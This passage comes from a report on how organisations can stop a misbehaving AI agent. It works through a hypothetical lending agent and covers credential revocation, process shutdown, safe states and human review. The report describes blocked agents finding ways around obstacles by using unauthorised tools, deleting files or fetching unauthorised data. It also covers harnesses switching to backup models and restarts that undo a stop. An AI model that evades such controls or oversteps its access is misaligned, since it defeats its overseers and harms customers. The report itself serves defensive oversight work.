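No token can then outlast the one it came from, so every token in the chain expires by 10:00. But a sub-agent started at 9:58 gets only two minutes. If the sub-agent needs longer, the lending agent has to log in again for a new token, and the server will refuse if an administrator has disabled the lending agent's identity.

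Alternatively, the server can check for revocation at each exchange, so it would refuse the request at 9:59. A token issued to a sub-agent just before the revocation would still last its full 60 minutes, but nobody could exchange it for another, so access would end within *L* of the revocation. The server has to check every token in the chain. If it checks only the one it receives, it will accept a sub-agent's unrevoked token even after an administrator has revoked the lending agent's token.

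Entra does something similar for delegated work. When an agent exchanges a user's token for one that works on another resource, Entra reapplies the organisation's access policies, so a block set up in the meantime prevents the exchange. Microsoft points out that the user is the subject of such a token, so the blocking policy has to apply to users, not only to the agent's identity.

A lender can impose these rules only on its own authorization server. If a vendor's agent checks the payslips, the vendor's server sets how long that agent's tokens last. South finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well within one organisation but may fall short across several.

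### What the products' switches do

Once an administrator has taken all three steps of Okta's kill switch, the agent can't obtain new tokens. According to Okta's support page, its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff.

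Disabling the authorization server, the last of the three steps, can also affect other applications that depend on it. In October, Okta began letting customers put several tool servers behind a single authorization server. This saves work during set-up, but an administrator who follows all three steps may then cut off every agent that uses any of those tools. This is another reason to give an important agent its own authorization server.

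Okta's marketing makes broader claims about the switch. In a datasheet, Okta calls manual deactivation an instant kill switch, but explains that it prevents new token requests and future authorizations. An announcement goes further, claiming that Universal Logout for AI Agents can instantly revoke all access tokens across the enterprise. Okta can cancel tokens in its own records at once, but a system that checks them offline won't be affected unless it also receives the logout signal. Each application has to add support for Universal Logout separately, and the production release notes of 12 November (Okta, 2026) list a single application that had just done so.

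The switch still appears to be manual. Okta's support page says that automatic triggers are planned, but neither the November release notes nor Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a list of changes to the product up to 19 November, mentions any. The list does include a new way to revoke individual sessions of customer-facing agents.

Entra requires fewer steps, because disabling the agent's identity or its blueprint is enough. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, this prevents the agent from receiving tokens and authenticating, so here too the agent keeps tokens it already has, except where pushed events apply.

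Blocking every agent in the organisation takes separate policies for agents that log in as themselves, agents with their own user accounts, and people who sign in to agents. Setting up only the first policy leaves the other two groups unblocked. Older agents that Microsoft's tools created as ordinary applications have no agent identity, so they need separate treatment. Microsoft recommends running the policies in a trial mode first to see what they would block, which is a good reason to prepare them before an emergency.

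Disabling a blueprint in Microsoft Entra stops its agents from authenticating and keeps the records for an investigation. Deleting the blueprint is a poor way to stop them quickly, because Entra deletes the agent identities made from it in the background, and Microsoft warns that this can take hours or days.

Entra can also act without an administrator. A preview feature refuses tokens to agents that Microsoft's software rates as risky. But Microsoft bases the rating on detections that run offline, after the activity, and the block applies only to new tokens. For ordinary applications, an administrator can mark the identity as compromised, which sends a revocation event. According to *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), this works only if the application's tokens carry the marker for pushed events.

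SailPoint's software logs in to Entra with its own identity to collect account data. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a checkbox that opts in to pushed events. With the box ticked, a long-running job fails if an administrator disables the software's identity while the job is running. Someone stopping an agent would want this, though a job that fails halfway can leave incomplete data behind.

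| | Okta | Microsoft Entra | SailPoint's connection to Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to do | Disable three components | Disable the identity or its blueprint | Disable its identity in Entra |
| Existing tokens | Work until expiry unless an administrator revokes them | Work until expiry unless pushed events apply | Stop working during a job, if the customer has opted in |
| Automatic trigger | Planned | Risk-based block on new tokens, in preview | An event from Entra |

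### Is an agent with its own identity easier to stop?

The main argument for a separate identity is that an administrator can disable the agent without locking out anyone else. This also makes people more willing to stop the agent. By the earlier arithmetic, most of the on-call officer's stops may be needless, and if the agent used a colleague's login, each one would lock the colleague out of her own work. Turning her account back on would not restore her access immediately. Microsoft gives a typical delay of 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange.

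An agent that uses a person's login can nevertheless be faster to cut off than one with its own identity. Entra's pushed events cover more services for people than for software, so an agent that uses a loan officer's account might lose access to Exchange within five minutes of an administrator disabling that account. With its own identity and a direct connection to Exchange, the same agent could continue until its token expired. The same difference exists in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software developers, where tokens last up to an hour. *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced pushed events so that users can be cut off sooner. If Microsoft's page on software identities is current, these events don't cover a coding agent with its own identity.

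Microsoft could fix this weakness in its current coverage by adding services. The weakness doesn't justify lending an agent a password, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

A more lasting problem is that no single action revokes an agent's access to independent services. Disabling the agent's identity doesn't affect the credit bureau's key, and Microsoft states that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra's access policies entirely. An Entra agent identity also can't access resources in another organisation's directory, according to Microsoft, so an agent that deals with outside companies will usually need other credentials for them. Disabling the identity that the administrator sees may therefore remove only part of the agent's access.

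The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the alternatives. An agent that used a loan officer's password or shared a login with five others would also need a key for the bureau. A separate identity at least gives the lender a place to record all the agent's outside credentials, if somebody keeps the record up to date.

A lender can reduce the problem by sending the agent's requests through a single gateway and keeping the credentials for outside services there. In September, Okta announced such a gateway, which checks identity and policy on every tool call. Surapani and colleagues likewise recommend authorizing each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad access at the start. If the gateway held the bureau's key and the agent did not, blocking the agent at the gateway would stop its credit checks from the next call, without anyone contacting the bureau. But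 all the agents behind the gateway would then depend on it.

Without a gateway, the order of the administrator's steps matters. The agent keeps its access to each system until somebody revokes it there, and then for as long as its token remains valid. If she disables the agent's identity first, it could release money for up to another 60 minutes, or 70 if she spends ten minutes on the phone to the credit bureau beforehand. She would do better to start by blocking the agent at the payment system, which would refuse the next payment. She could then disable the identity and phone the bureau last, because an unnecessary credit report does far less damage than a bad loan.

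## What else must be stopped, and what is a safe state?

If the administrator blocks the lending agent at the payment system, disables its identity and has the credit bureau delete its key, the harness is still running. It keeps calling the model, which keeps producing requests that the other systems refuse. But an agent that meets an obstacle may find a way around it. The Finnish trade site ETN gives examples from the security company Check Point, in which a blocked agent uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files or fetches data from unauthorised sources. If the administrator has overlooked a credential, the agent could find it while the harness is running.

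### What can go on after revocation

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The lending agent is much smaller, but it also has several parts that can keep working independently.

| What can go on | At the lender | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | It retries refused payments and changes files on its own machine | Ending the process, or shutting down the machine |
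| Access to a model | The harness gets a new decision every few seconds | Closing the route to every model, including backups |
| Network connections | A session opened this morning still sends letters | Isolating the machine from the network, or ending the session at the mail server |
| Scheduled restarts | A timer starts the overnight run at 11 p.m. | Disabling the timer and any automatic replacement |
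| Sub-agents | The payslip checker finishes its batch on another machine | Ending each sub-agent's process |
| Instructions that other systems have accepted | Payments wait in a queue | Cancelling them in the system that holds them |

Cutting off the model is unreliable because the harness may switch to a backup. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the harness could switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's and eventually to one from abroad, so someone has to shut down the harness itself. Parts of a harness, such as a routine that sends approved letters every hour, may also work without a model.

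Nguyen also argues that a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping it. That may be true of an agent whose copies nobody can locate. The lender is in a better position because it installed the agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told the same newspaper that stopping AI in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. The lender can do this only if it has a list of every machine that runs the harness or its sub-agents.

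Engineers add automatic restarts to make systems reliable, but these can also undo a deliberate stop. Cloud software commonly keeps a set number of copies of a program running and replaces any that die, whether they crashed or someone stopped them on purpose. An engineer who ends the lending agent's process may therefore find a new one running seconds later. She has to set the number of copies to zero first.

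Sub-agents may also need to be stopped separately, because ending a program doesn't necessarily end the programs it started, and won't end any on another machine. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the NCSC's August guidance warns that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

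### A typed "stop" and an enforced one

Someone who types "stop" into the agent's chat window is only asking the model to stop. The harness adds the word to the text it sends to the model. The model may reply that it has stopped and request no more tools, and then nothing further happens in that conversation. But it may also request another tool, and the harness will carry out that request as usual.

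Even if the model complies, the message may not stop everything. It may not reach the model until the current tool call finishes. The payslip sub-agent has its own conversation with the model, so it doesn't receive the message unless the harness passes it on. At 11 p.m. the timer starts a new conversation that doesn't contain the message.

Ending the process makes the operating system remove the program from memory, regardless of what the model would have produced next. Closing a gateway also works from outside the agent, by preventing its requests from reaching the systems behind the gateway.

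A stop button in the harness's own interface falls between the two. It breaks the loop in code, without relying on the model to comply, but it depends on a working harness and may do nothing if the harness has frozen. The lender should have a second way to stop the agent that doesn't run through the harness.

Some suppliers have moved their controls outside the model for this reason. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this for its Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk, so Microsoft moved control from the model to the runtime, the software environment around it. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, confines each agent to an isolated sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine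 an agent that tries to leave. Separate hardware is useful because a control on the agent's own machine can fail when that machine fails.

### CrowdStrike's kill switch

On 3 November, the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch, which covers several of the layers in the table. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors an organisation's agents. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, when an authorised administrator triggers the switch, it terminates the running agent, prevents the agent from launching again and cuts off its access to the organisation's network. Falcon Guardian records each action in an audit trail.

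The first of these is incomplete. The switch stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer the agent runs on). DQ Channels, a trade publication, also lists endpoint termination as the next planned step. The gateway is a central point that inspects traffic between agents and models, so a stop there probably cuts the agent off from its model but leaves its process running. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) criticises rival tools that watch only the network, because they cannot detect when an agent uses a model stored on its own computer. The same criticism seems to apply to the kill switch until the endpoint version arrives.

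The two announcements also differ on whether the agent is blocked from relaunching only on a chosen computer or group of computers, or across the whole organisation. A lender whose harness could start on a machine outside the chosen group would need to know which is correct. The network cut-off applies to the company's own network, so it may not stop an agent on a vendor's servers, and it cannot stop payments that the bank has already accepted.

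Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Both companies have a commercial interest. Mitiga sells security monitoring, and CrowdStrike's chief executive called agent safety a "massive market opportunity", as The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports. Parnes still has a point, particularly where several agents share one identity.

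### An order of operations for the lending agent

No single product stops everything in the table, so the lender needs a written sequence of steps. It could later defend the following order to a regulator or its own board.

1. **Block new actions.** The administrator blocks the agent at the payment system and the mail system, or closes the gateway if there is one, and stops the website from passing on applications. This comes first because it takes effect at the next request and doesn't require anyone to find every process. Some applicants will be left with an approval and no money, and staff will have to deal with them in the fourth step.

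2. **Stop the process and its sub-agents.** An engineer disables the timers and automatic replacement, ends the main agent, and then ends the sub-agents. If she began with the sub-agents, the main agent could start new ones. A running process also holds useful evidence in memory, such as its conversation with the model and the tasks it has under way, and ending the process erases it. Since the first step has already prevented new payments and letters, she usually has time to freeze the process and copy its memory before ending it.

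3. **Revoke.** The administrator disables the identity, cancels tokens where she can and asks the bureau to delete its key. Tokens can outlast revocation and outside companies take time to answer the phone, so this is too slow to come first. It is still necessary, because anyone who restarted the harness would otherwise give the agent back its access.

4. **Settle work in progress.** Credit officers go through everything the agent had started and finish it, cancel it or put it right. They do this with their own accounts, so that nobody has to switch the agent's identity back on.

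5. **Preserve logs.** The engineer copies the records of the harness, the gateway, the identity system and the payment system to storage that the people involved can't alter. She does this before routine deletion removes them.

Revocation should instead come first if someone may have stolen a credential, because ending the lender's process doesn't stop a thief from using the same key on another computer. It should also come first if the engineers can't find every copy of the harness.

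The steps may also need to change to preserve logs. A temporary cloud machine may lose its disk when it shuts down. If the harness keeps its only log on that disk, the engineer has to copy the log before the second step. The lender can avoid this by sending logs to separate storage from the day the agent goes live.

A person working alone would take these steps in order, but a team can overlap them. While the engineer ends processes, a colleague can call the bureau and a credit officer can start on the most urgent loans. Nobody should delay the first step to wait for the others.

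### Cutting the power or braking

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares a kill switch for agents to the red emergency button beside a factory machine, which stops the machine at once. Machine designers have more than one kind of stop, though, and the differences are useful here. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three:

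- A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the parts that drive the machine, and it coasts to rest.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it once the machine is still.
- A category 2 stop also brakes under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Cutting a machine's power at once can be more dangerous than braking it first. A heavy roller may keep turning for a minute without power, while a powered brake would stop it in seconds. An emergency stop must be either category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which cuts it after the machine has stopped. The designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 leaves the power on after the stop, so it isn't allowed for emergencies because the machine could start moving again.

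For the lending agent, a category 0 stop means closing the gateway and ending every process immediately, even if work is unfinished. A category 1 stop blocks new applications, gives the agent perhaps five minutes to finish the payments and records it has begun, and then ends its processes and revokes its credentials. Pausing the agent while its harness is still running and its credentials are still valid is equivalent to a category 2 stop. That is fine for maintenance but unsafe to rely on when the agent is doing harm.

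A controlled stop requires some trust in the agent's next few actions. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the lender can't trust it at all, and five minutes of tidying up would give the attacker more time to do damage. The case of the misread payslips is less obvious because the agent isn't hostile. But the loans it would finish in those five minutes may be bad, so the lender should stop it at once and have officers complete the good loans by hand. A category 1 stop makes more sense when the fault doesn't affect the loans, for example if the agent has begun putting the wrong branch address on its letters. Letting it send the payments it has started would then do less damage than leaving borrowers without their money.

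The time limit on a controlled stop has to be enforced from outside the harness. If the harness controls when cleanup ends, a task that never finishes will keep the agent running indefinitely. A separate timer should end the process after five minutes, whether or not cleanup is complete.

A machine that has stopped safely will normally still be safe the next day, but halting an agent can become harmful as time passes. In the earlier example, the halt did the couple no harm on the first day. Whether it harmed them the next day, when they were due to buy their house, depended on the lender's staff.

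The lender needs to know how long each kind of unfinished work can wait and who will take it over. A refusal letter might wait a week, but a payment for a house purchase might be due by ten the next morning, so a credit officer must have the file, the authority to release the money and a working login before then. If no officer can process loans without the agent, the lender has no safe state during working hours, however good its stop control is. This is also relevant to Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, which requires a halt "in a safe state". A provider can build a controlled stop and list the agent's open tasks, but it can't supply the officers needed to take over those tasks.

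### A payment, a record and a letter

Halting the agent doesn't undo what it has done. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has sent, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Likewise, preventing further changes to customer records doesn't correct the changes already made.

Suppose the agent requested a £5,000 payment one second before the engineer ended its process. The harness never received a reply, so its log doesn't show whether the money went out, and an officer has to check the payment system. If the payment is still waiting, she can cancel it, or let it go through if the loan is good. Once the bank has paid it out, the lender usually can't take the money back by itself, but it can ask the borrower to return it or offer the borrower easier terms.

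Software engineers call such a remedy a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. It seldom restores the original state exactly. A borrower who has already paid a builder can't simply send the £5,000 back, and an offer of easier terms costs the lender money.

The missing reply also creates a risk at restart. The harness may find a payment with no confirmation and send it again, so the borrower receives £10,000. To prevent this, the harness can attach a unique reference to each payment, and the payment system can refuse any payment whose reference it has already received. Both measures must be in place before the halt.

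The lender can increase the number of payments it is able to cancel by holding each one for a fixed time before sending it to the bank. If the agent releases bad loans at a steady rate *r*, the time to halt is *T* and the holding time is *H*, then

bad loans that reach borrowers = *r* × (*T* − *H*), or none if *H* is longer than *T*

In the earlier example, the agent released one bad loan every ten minutes and took 430 minutes to halt, which made 43 loans.

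| Holding time | Officers can still cancel | Loans that reach borrowers | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43 | £215,000 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 40 | £200,000 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 19 | £95,000 |
| 8 hours | 43 | 0 | £0 |

Holding payments for a minute longer therefore helps as much as detecting the problem a minute sooner, and it is probably much easier to achieve. The figures assume that officers cancel the held payments as soon as the agent stops. Otherwise, payments will keep leaving the queue. Holding also makes every honest borrower wait longer for the money, so the lender may want to hold only large or unusual loans.

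A half-written record is sometimes easier to handle, because a database can group several changes into one transaction and discard them all if the process stops before the transaction is complete. This protection normally covers only one database. For example, the agent may have marked a loan as approved in the customer database but not yet created the repayment schedule in the accounts system. Each system's records are valid by its own rules, so neither will raise an alarm. An officer has to compare the two and either add the schedule or reverse the approval. She needs the logs to do this, so they should be preserved even if no one plans an investigation.

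The agent can't take back a letter that is already in the post. If it wrongly refused someone, the lender can send a correction, but the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime. If it wrongly approved someone, the lender may have to honour the offer. If it sent an applicant's payslips to a stranger, the lender can't undo the disclosure and can only report it to the applicant and possibly to the data protection authority. Under EU law, the lender generally has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

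| Work in progress | Can cancel | Can compensate for | Can only report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | While the lender's own system holds it | After the bank has paid it out, if the borrower cooperates | If the money is gone and the borrower can't be found |
| Record | Before the database makes the change final | Afterwards, with a correcting entry | If someone has already relied on the wrong entry |
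| Letter | While it is in the print or mail queue | After posting, with a corrected letter | If it disclosed private information |

Gulf News advises staff to check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active before they restart the agent. Otherwise the agent may resume the same faulty task.

### Slower, read-only, approved or halted

A full halt isn't always justified, and suppliers have begun to sell narrower measures. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes several. Straiker's product can suspend one agent, withdraw its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline completely. JetStream Security's can disable one agent without affecting others. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. The lender could use four levels.

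**A slower rate** limits how many actions the agent can take in an hour. It is enough when someone has noticed something odd and needs time to look into it. At one bad loan every ten minutes, the agent made four in the 40 minutes that the officer and the head of lending took to decide. With a limit of one loan an hour, it would have made at most one. A gateway is a natural place for the limit because it can also monitor for warning signs. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security specialist suggests looking there for sudden jumps in the number of calls and unusually large withdrawals of data. A slower rate does not help if a single action could be disastrous, such as deleting the customer database.

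**Read-only access** lets the agent look things up and draft decisions but not send, pay or change anything. This would be enough for the misread payslips, because the bad approvals would remain drafts until an officer dealt with them. It would not be enough if the agent were leaking applicants' data, because many tools that seem only to read also send data out, as when an agent puts a person's details into a web search.

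**Approval for each action** lets the agent keep working, but a person has to agree before anything takes effect. It suits a fault that affects only some cases and that an officer can recognise from what her screen shows. If the screen shows the income that the sub-agent read from the payslip, but not the payslip itself, she will approve the same bad loans. Approval is also slow. If the agent decides 30 applications an hour and an officer needs five minutes for each, she can clear only 12 an hour, so the lender would need three officers to keep up.

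**A full halt** is the right choice when nobody knows what is wrong, an attacker may be in control, the agent has already got around a narrower measure, or the narrower measure has never been tested. An agent that can still make payments is more dangerous when an officer believes it is read-only than when she knows it is running normally.

The lender might well slow the agent and make it read-only at the same time, because a slowed agent can still make payments and a read-only one can still work at full speed. An officer on night duty can also apply these milder measures with less hesitation than a full halt. It would make sense to let her use either one whenever she is uneasy, and to move to a full halt if she can't find an explanation within a set time.

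### The case against relying on shutdown

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued in an essay published on 23 November that kill switches get too much attention. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep "as a last resort" while the ordinary brakes and steering keep them safe (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*). He wants developers to focus on permissions, monitoring and stress tests. His principle is that engineers should control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside" a system (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*).

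Garman's company, AWS, sells the cloud services on which customers would build these controls. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that he also wants companies to be bold in deploying AI. AWS earns more when they are. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. This advice is sound but fits some agents better than others. The lending agent has no operator at two in the morning, so the lender would have to choose some other limit.

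His analogy doesn't support doing without a kill switch, because carmakers still fit an emergency brake to cars with excellent ordinary brakes, and inspectors still test it. The dispute is about how much effort to put into the kill switch and how much into ordinary controls. For the lender, a limit on loan size and a hold on payments would probably prevent more losses in a typical year than a faster stop would, but they wouldn't help much if the limit itself failed.

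Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fox News that there won't be a single kill switch "that can fix all our problems", though emergency overrides at different layers can help with some of them. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that she was thinking of AI that runs on computers outside American control or fully autonomously. A lender stopping its own agent has a much easier task, but her point about layers still applies.

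Other critics worry about disruption. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses could lose whole workflows overnight if a frontier model were shut down. Halting a single agent is far less disruptive, provided it doesn't share its harness, gateway or credentials with other agents.

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one. Shutting down a data centre stops everybody's work in it and exposes the company to angry customers and legal claims. If it isn't liable for the harm that follows from not acting, he told USA Today, using the switch may not be rational for it. The on-call officer's rule from earlier, *p* × *L* > *C*, can show the size of this effect. If only a share *s* of the loss *L* falls on the lender, the condition from its own point of view becomes

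*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

In the earlier example, the threshold for stopping the agent was about a 3 percent chance of a fault. If the lender bears only a tenth of the loss and wrongly refused applicants bear the rest, the lender gains from stopping only when the chance is above 29 percent. Making the lender liable would raise its share of the loss, *s*. Narrower measures would reduce the cost of acting, *C*. If a measure cost £600 instead of £6,000, the threshold would return to about 3 percent even for a lender that bears a tenth of the loss.

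The most developed alternative comes from Check Point, which calls it agentic steering. Software compares each action the agent plans with its original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. ETN reports that in Check Point's experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks roughly as well as blocking dangerous actions, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without security. ETN gives no figures, and Check Point, which sells security software, ran the experiments in a research setting, not on a commercial product.

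If the result holds up, it addresses a real problem. An agent that stops at every suspicious action leaves work half-finished, and Check Point warns that users will eventually look for ways around controls that interrupt them too often. But steering checks whether an action fits the task. Approving loans is the lending agent's task, so if its sub-agent misreads a payslip, the software would probably still let the resulting approval through.

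Check Point proposes using steering alongside the halt. Steering is for agents that pursue their task too single-mindedly, which Check Point considers a much more common problem than agents under an attacker's control. For an agent under an attacker's control, it wants an immediate, automatic stop, because a person can't react fast enough. An administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, so the switch alone would not meet that standard.

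Steering depends on the software that judges each action, rate limits depend on the gateway that counts actions, and approvals depend on an officer who is paying attention, even at night. If one of these fails, the agent acts without that restraint, so the lender needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on whatever failed. For example, if the gateway enforces the rate limit, an engineer should be able to end the agent's processes without going through the gateway.

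## Can a person notice the problem and act in time?

An engineer can end the lending agent's processes within a few minutes of being told to. Whether anyone tells her in time depends on where the lender has placed its people. An officer can approve each action before it takes effect, an officer can watch the agent and interrupt it, or an automatic rule can stop the agent and page the officer.

| | Officer approves each action | Officer watches and can interrupt | Rule stops the agent and pages the officer |
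|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | As long as she needs, because the action waits | From when the action appears on her screen until it takes effect, often seconds | The stop needs none of her time, and the restart waits for her |
| Workload | Grows with every action | Her full attention for as long as the agent runs | Grows with the number of alarms, including false ones |
| Typical failure | She approves without reading | She notices too late, or can't reach the stop | The rule misses a fault nobody foresaw, or she learns to dismiss alarms |

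At present the lender does none of these. Its officers check a sample of decisions afterwards, so they have plenty of time but find bad loans only after the lender has paid out the money.

### The cost of approving everything

Suppose the lending agent takes two consequential actions a minute, such as releasing a payment or sending a refusal, and an officer needs three minutes to review each one. Every minute, the agent creates six minutes of work:

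reviewers needed = actions per minute × minutes per review = 2 × 3 = 6

One agent therefore needs six reviewers on duty at all times. Because it runs day and night, that is 1,008 hours of work a week, or about 25 people working 40 hours each, without cover for holidays or illness. This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody takes a break and that work arrives evenly. In practice, a queue would build up.

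With only one reviewer, the lender could slow the agent to one action every three minutes, a sixth of its normal speed. Or the reviewer could try to keep up, with 30 seconds for each decision. Her rushed approvals would look the same in the records as careful ones, unless the software also logged how long she spent on them.

The lender could require approval only for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. If these are a share *f* of all actions, the number of reviewers falls to 6*f*. The share may be very small for some agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that share, two calls a minute would leave 23 calls a day to review, which would take a little over an hour.

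More of the lending agent's actions would be hard to undo. Nearly half the calls in that sample came from software engineering, where an agent can often restore a file it has changed, while the lending agent mostly makes payments and sends letters. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and could not see what happened in customers' systems afterwards.

### What approval catches

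Paying human reviewers is worthwhile only if they catch problems. The best figures for AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. That rate alone shows little about whether users catch harmful commands, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

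In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that looks for destructive or irreversible actions, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same 1,053 commands.

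The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A credit officer who reviews one action every three minutes would reach her fiftieth after two and a half hours, well before the end of her shift.

In this experiment, human testers added little to the automatic check. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent.

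These results probably understate what a good credit officer could do. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and had little to lose. An officer with a loan file and three minutes to read it is in a better position than someone clicking through prompts in the middle of another task. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The test conditions are less likely to explain the fall in attention over a session, since they were the same early and late.

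Experts also find it hard to correct a machine's advice. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of this tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, known as automation bias.

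People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task, and users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. They may be rejecting plans because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. The lender still has reason to try showing an officer a batch of similar loans once, with the evidence, instead of asking her to click 200 times.

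The legal scholar Melanie Fink examined what makes oversight under Article 14 effective in a chapter published in May. According to a summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026), she considers the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, and warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. Anthropic's testers had the authority to refuse, and the dangerous commands were clear enough for professionals to understand. The problem was probably their environment, where they had learned that approving was always the right answer.

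That set-up would probably have passed a checklist, since a person saw every prompt and could refuse it, but only an experiment on whether oversight works in practice would have revealed the 13.6 percent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how compliance tests might range from simple checklists to expensive experiments of this kind.

### Watching and interrupting

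A watcher lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, so she doesn't slow it down or have to click through prompts.

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let the agent run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action.

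That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). The study also doesn't count the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. It shows that people who know the tool steer it more, but not that they would catch a disaster.

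Time is the other difficulty. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a watcher who looks away to answer a colleague may miss all of it. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long when nothing is happening. At the lender, the agent takes an action every 30 seconds, so an officer who needs a minute to notice and react can prevent the third bad payment, but not the first two unless the lender holds payments before sending them.

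Watching agents also gets harder as their work becomes more complex, which may be when it matters most. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones.

### Letting a rule stop the agent

An automatic rule can stop the agent before the next payment and works equally well at any hour. A person then steps in after the stop to find out what happened and decide whether the agent can restart.

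Claude Code's automatic check blocks single actions, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user to approve each action. In an ordinary session the user may be at the keyboard, but the lending agent has no user at night, so its rule would have to halt it and page someone.

Where a rule only raises an alarm, somebody has to decide what happens if nobody can explain the alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new procedures for the most severe alerts. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. An agent taking two actions a minute could take 60 more in that time. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, which would remove the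 wait.

The price is false alarms. Suppose the lending agent takes 2,880 actions a day and one in 10,000 is seriously harmful. A rule catches 89 percent of those, like Anthropic's check, but also stops 1 percent of the harmless ones. The harm rate and the false alarm rate are invented. The results per day are:

real alarms = 2,880 × 0.0001 × 0.89 ≈ 0.26

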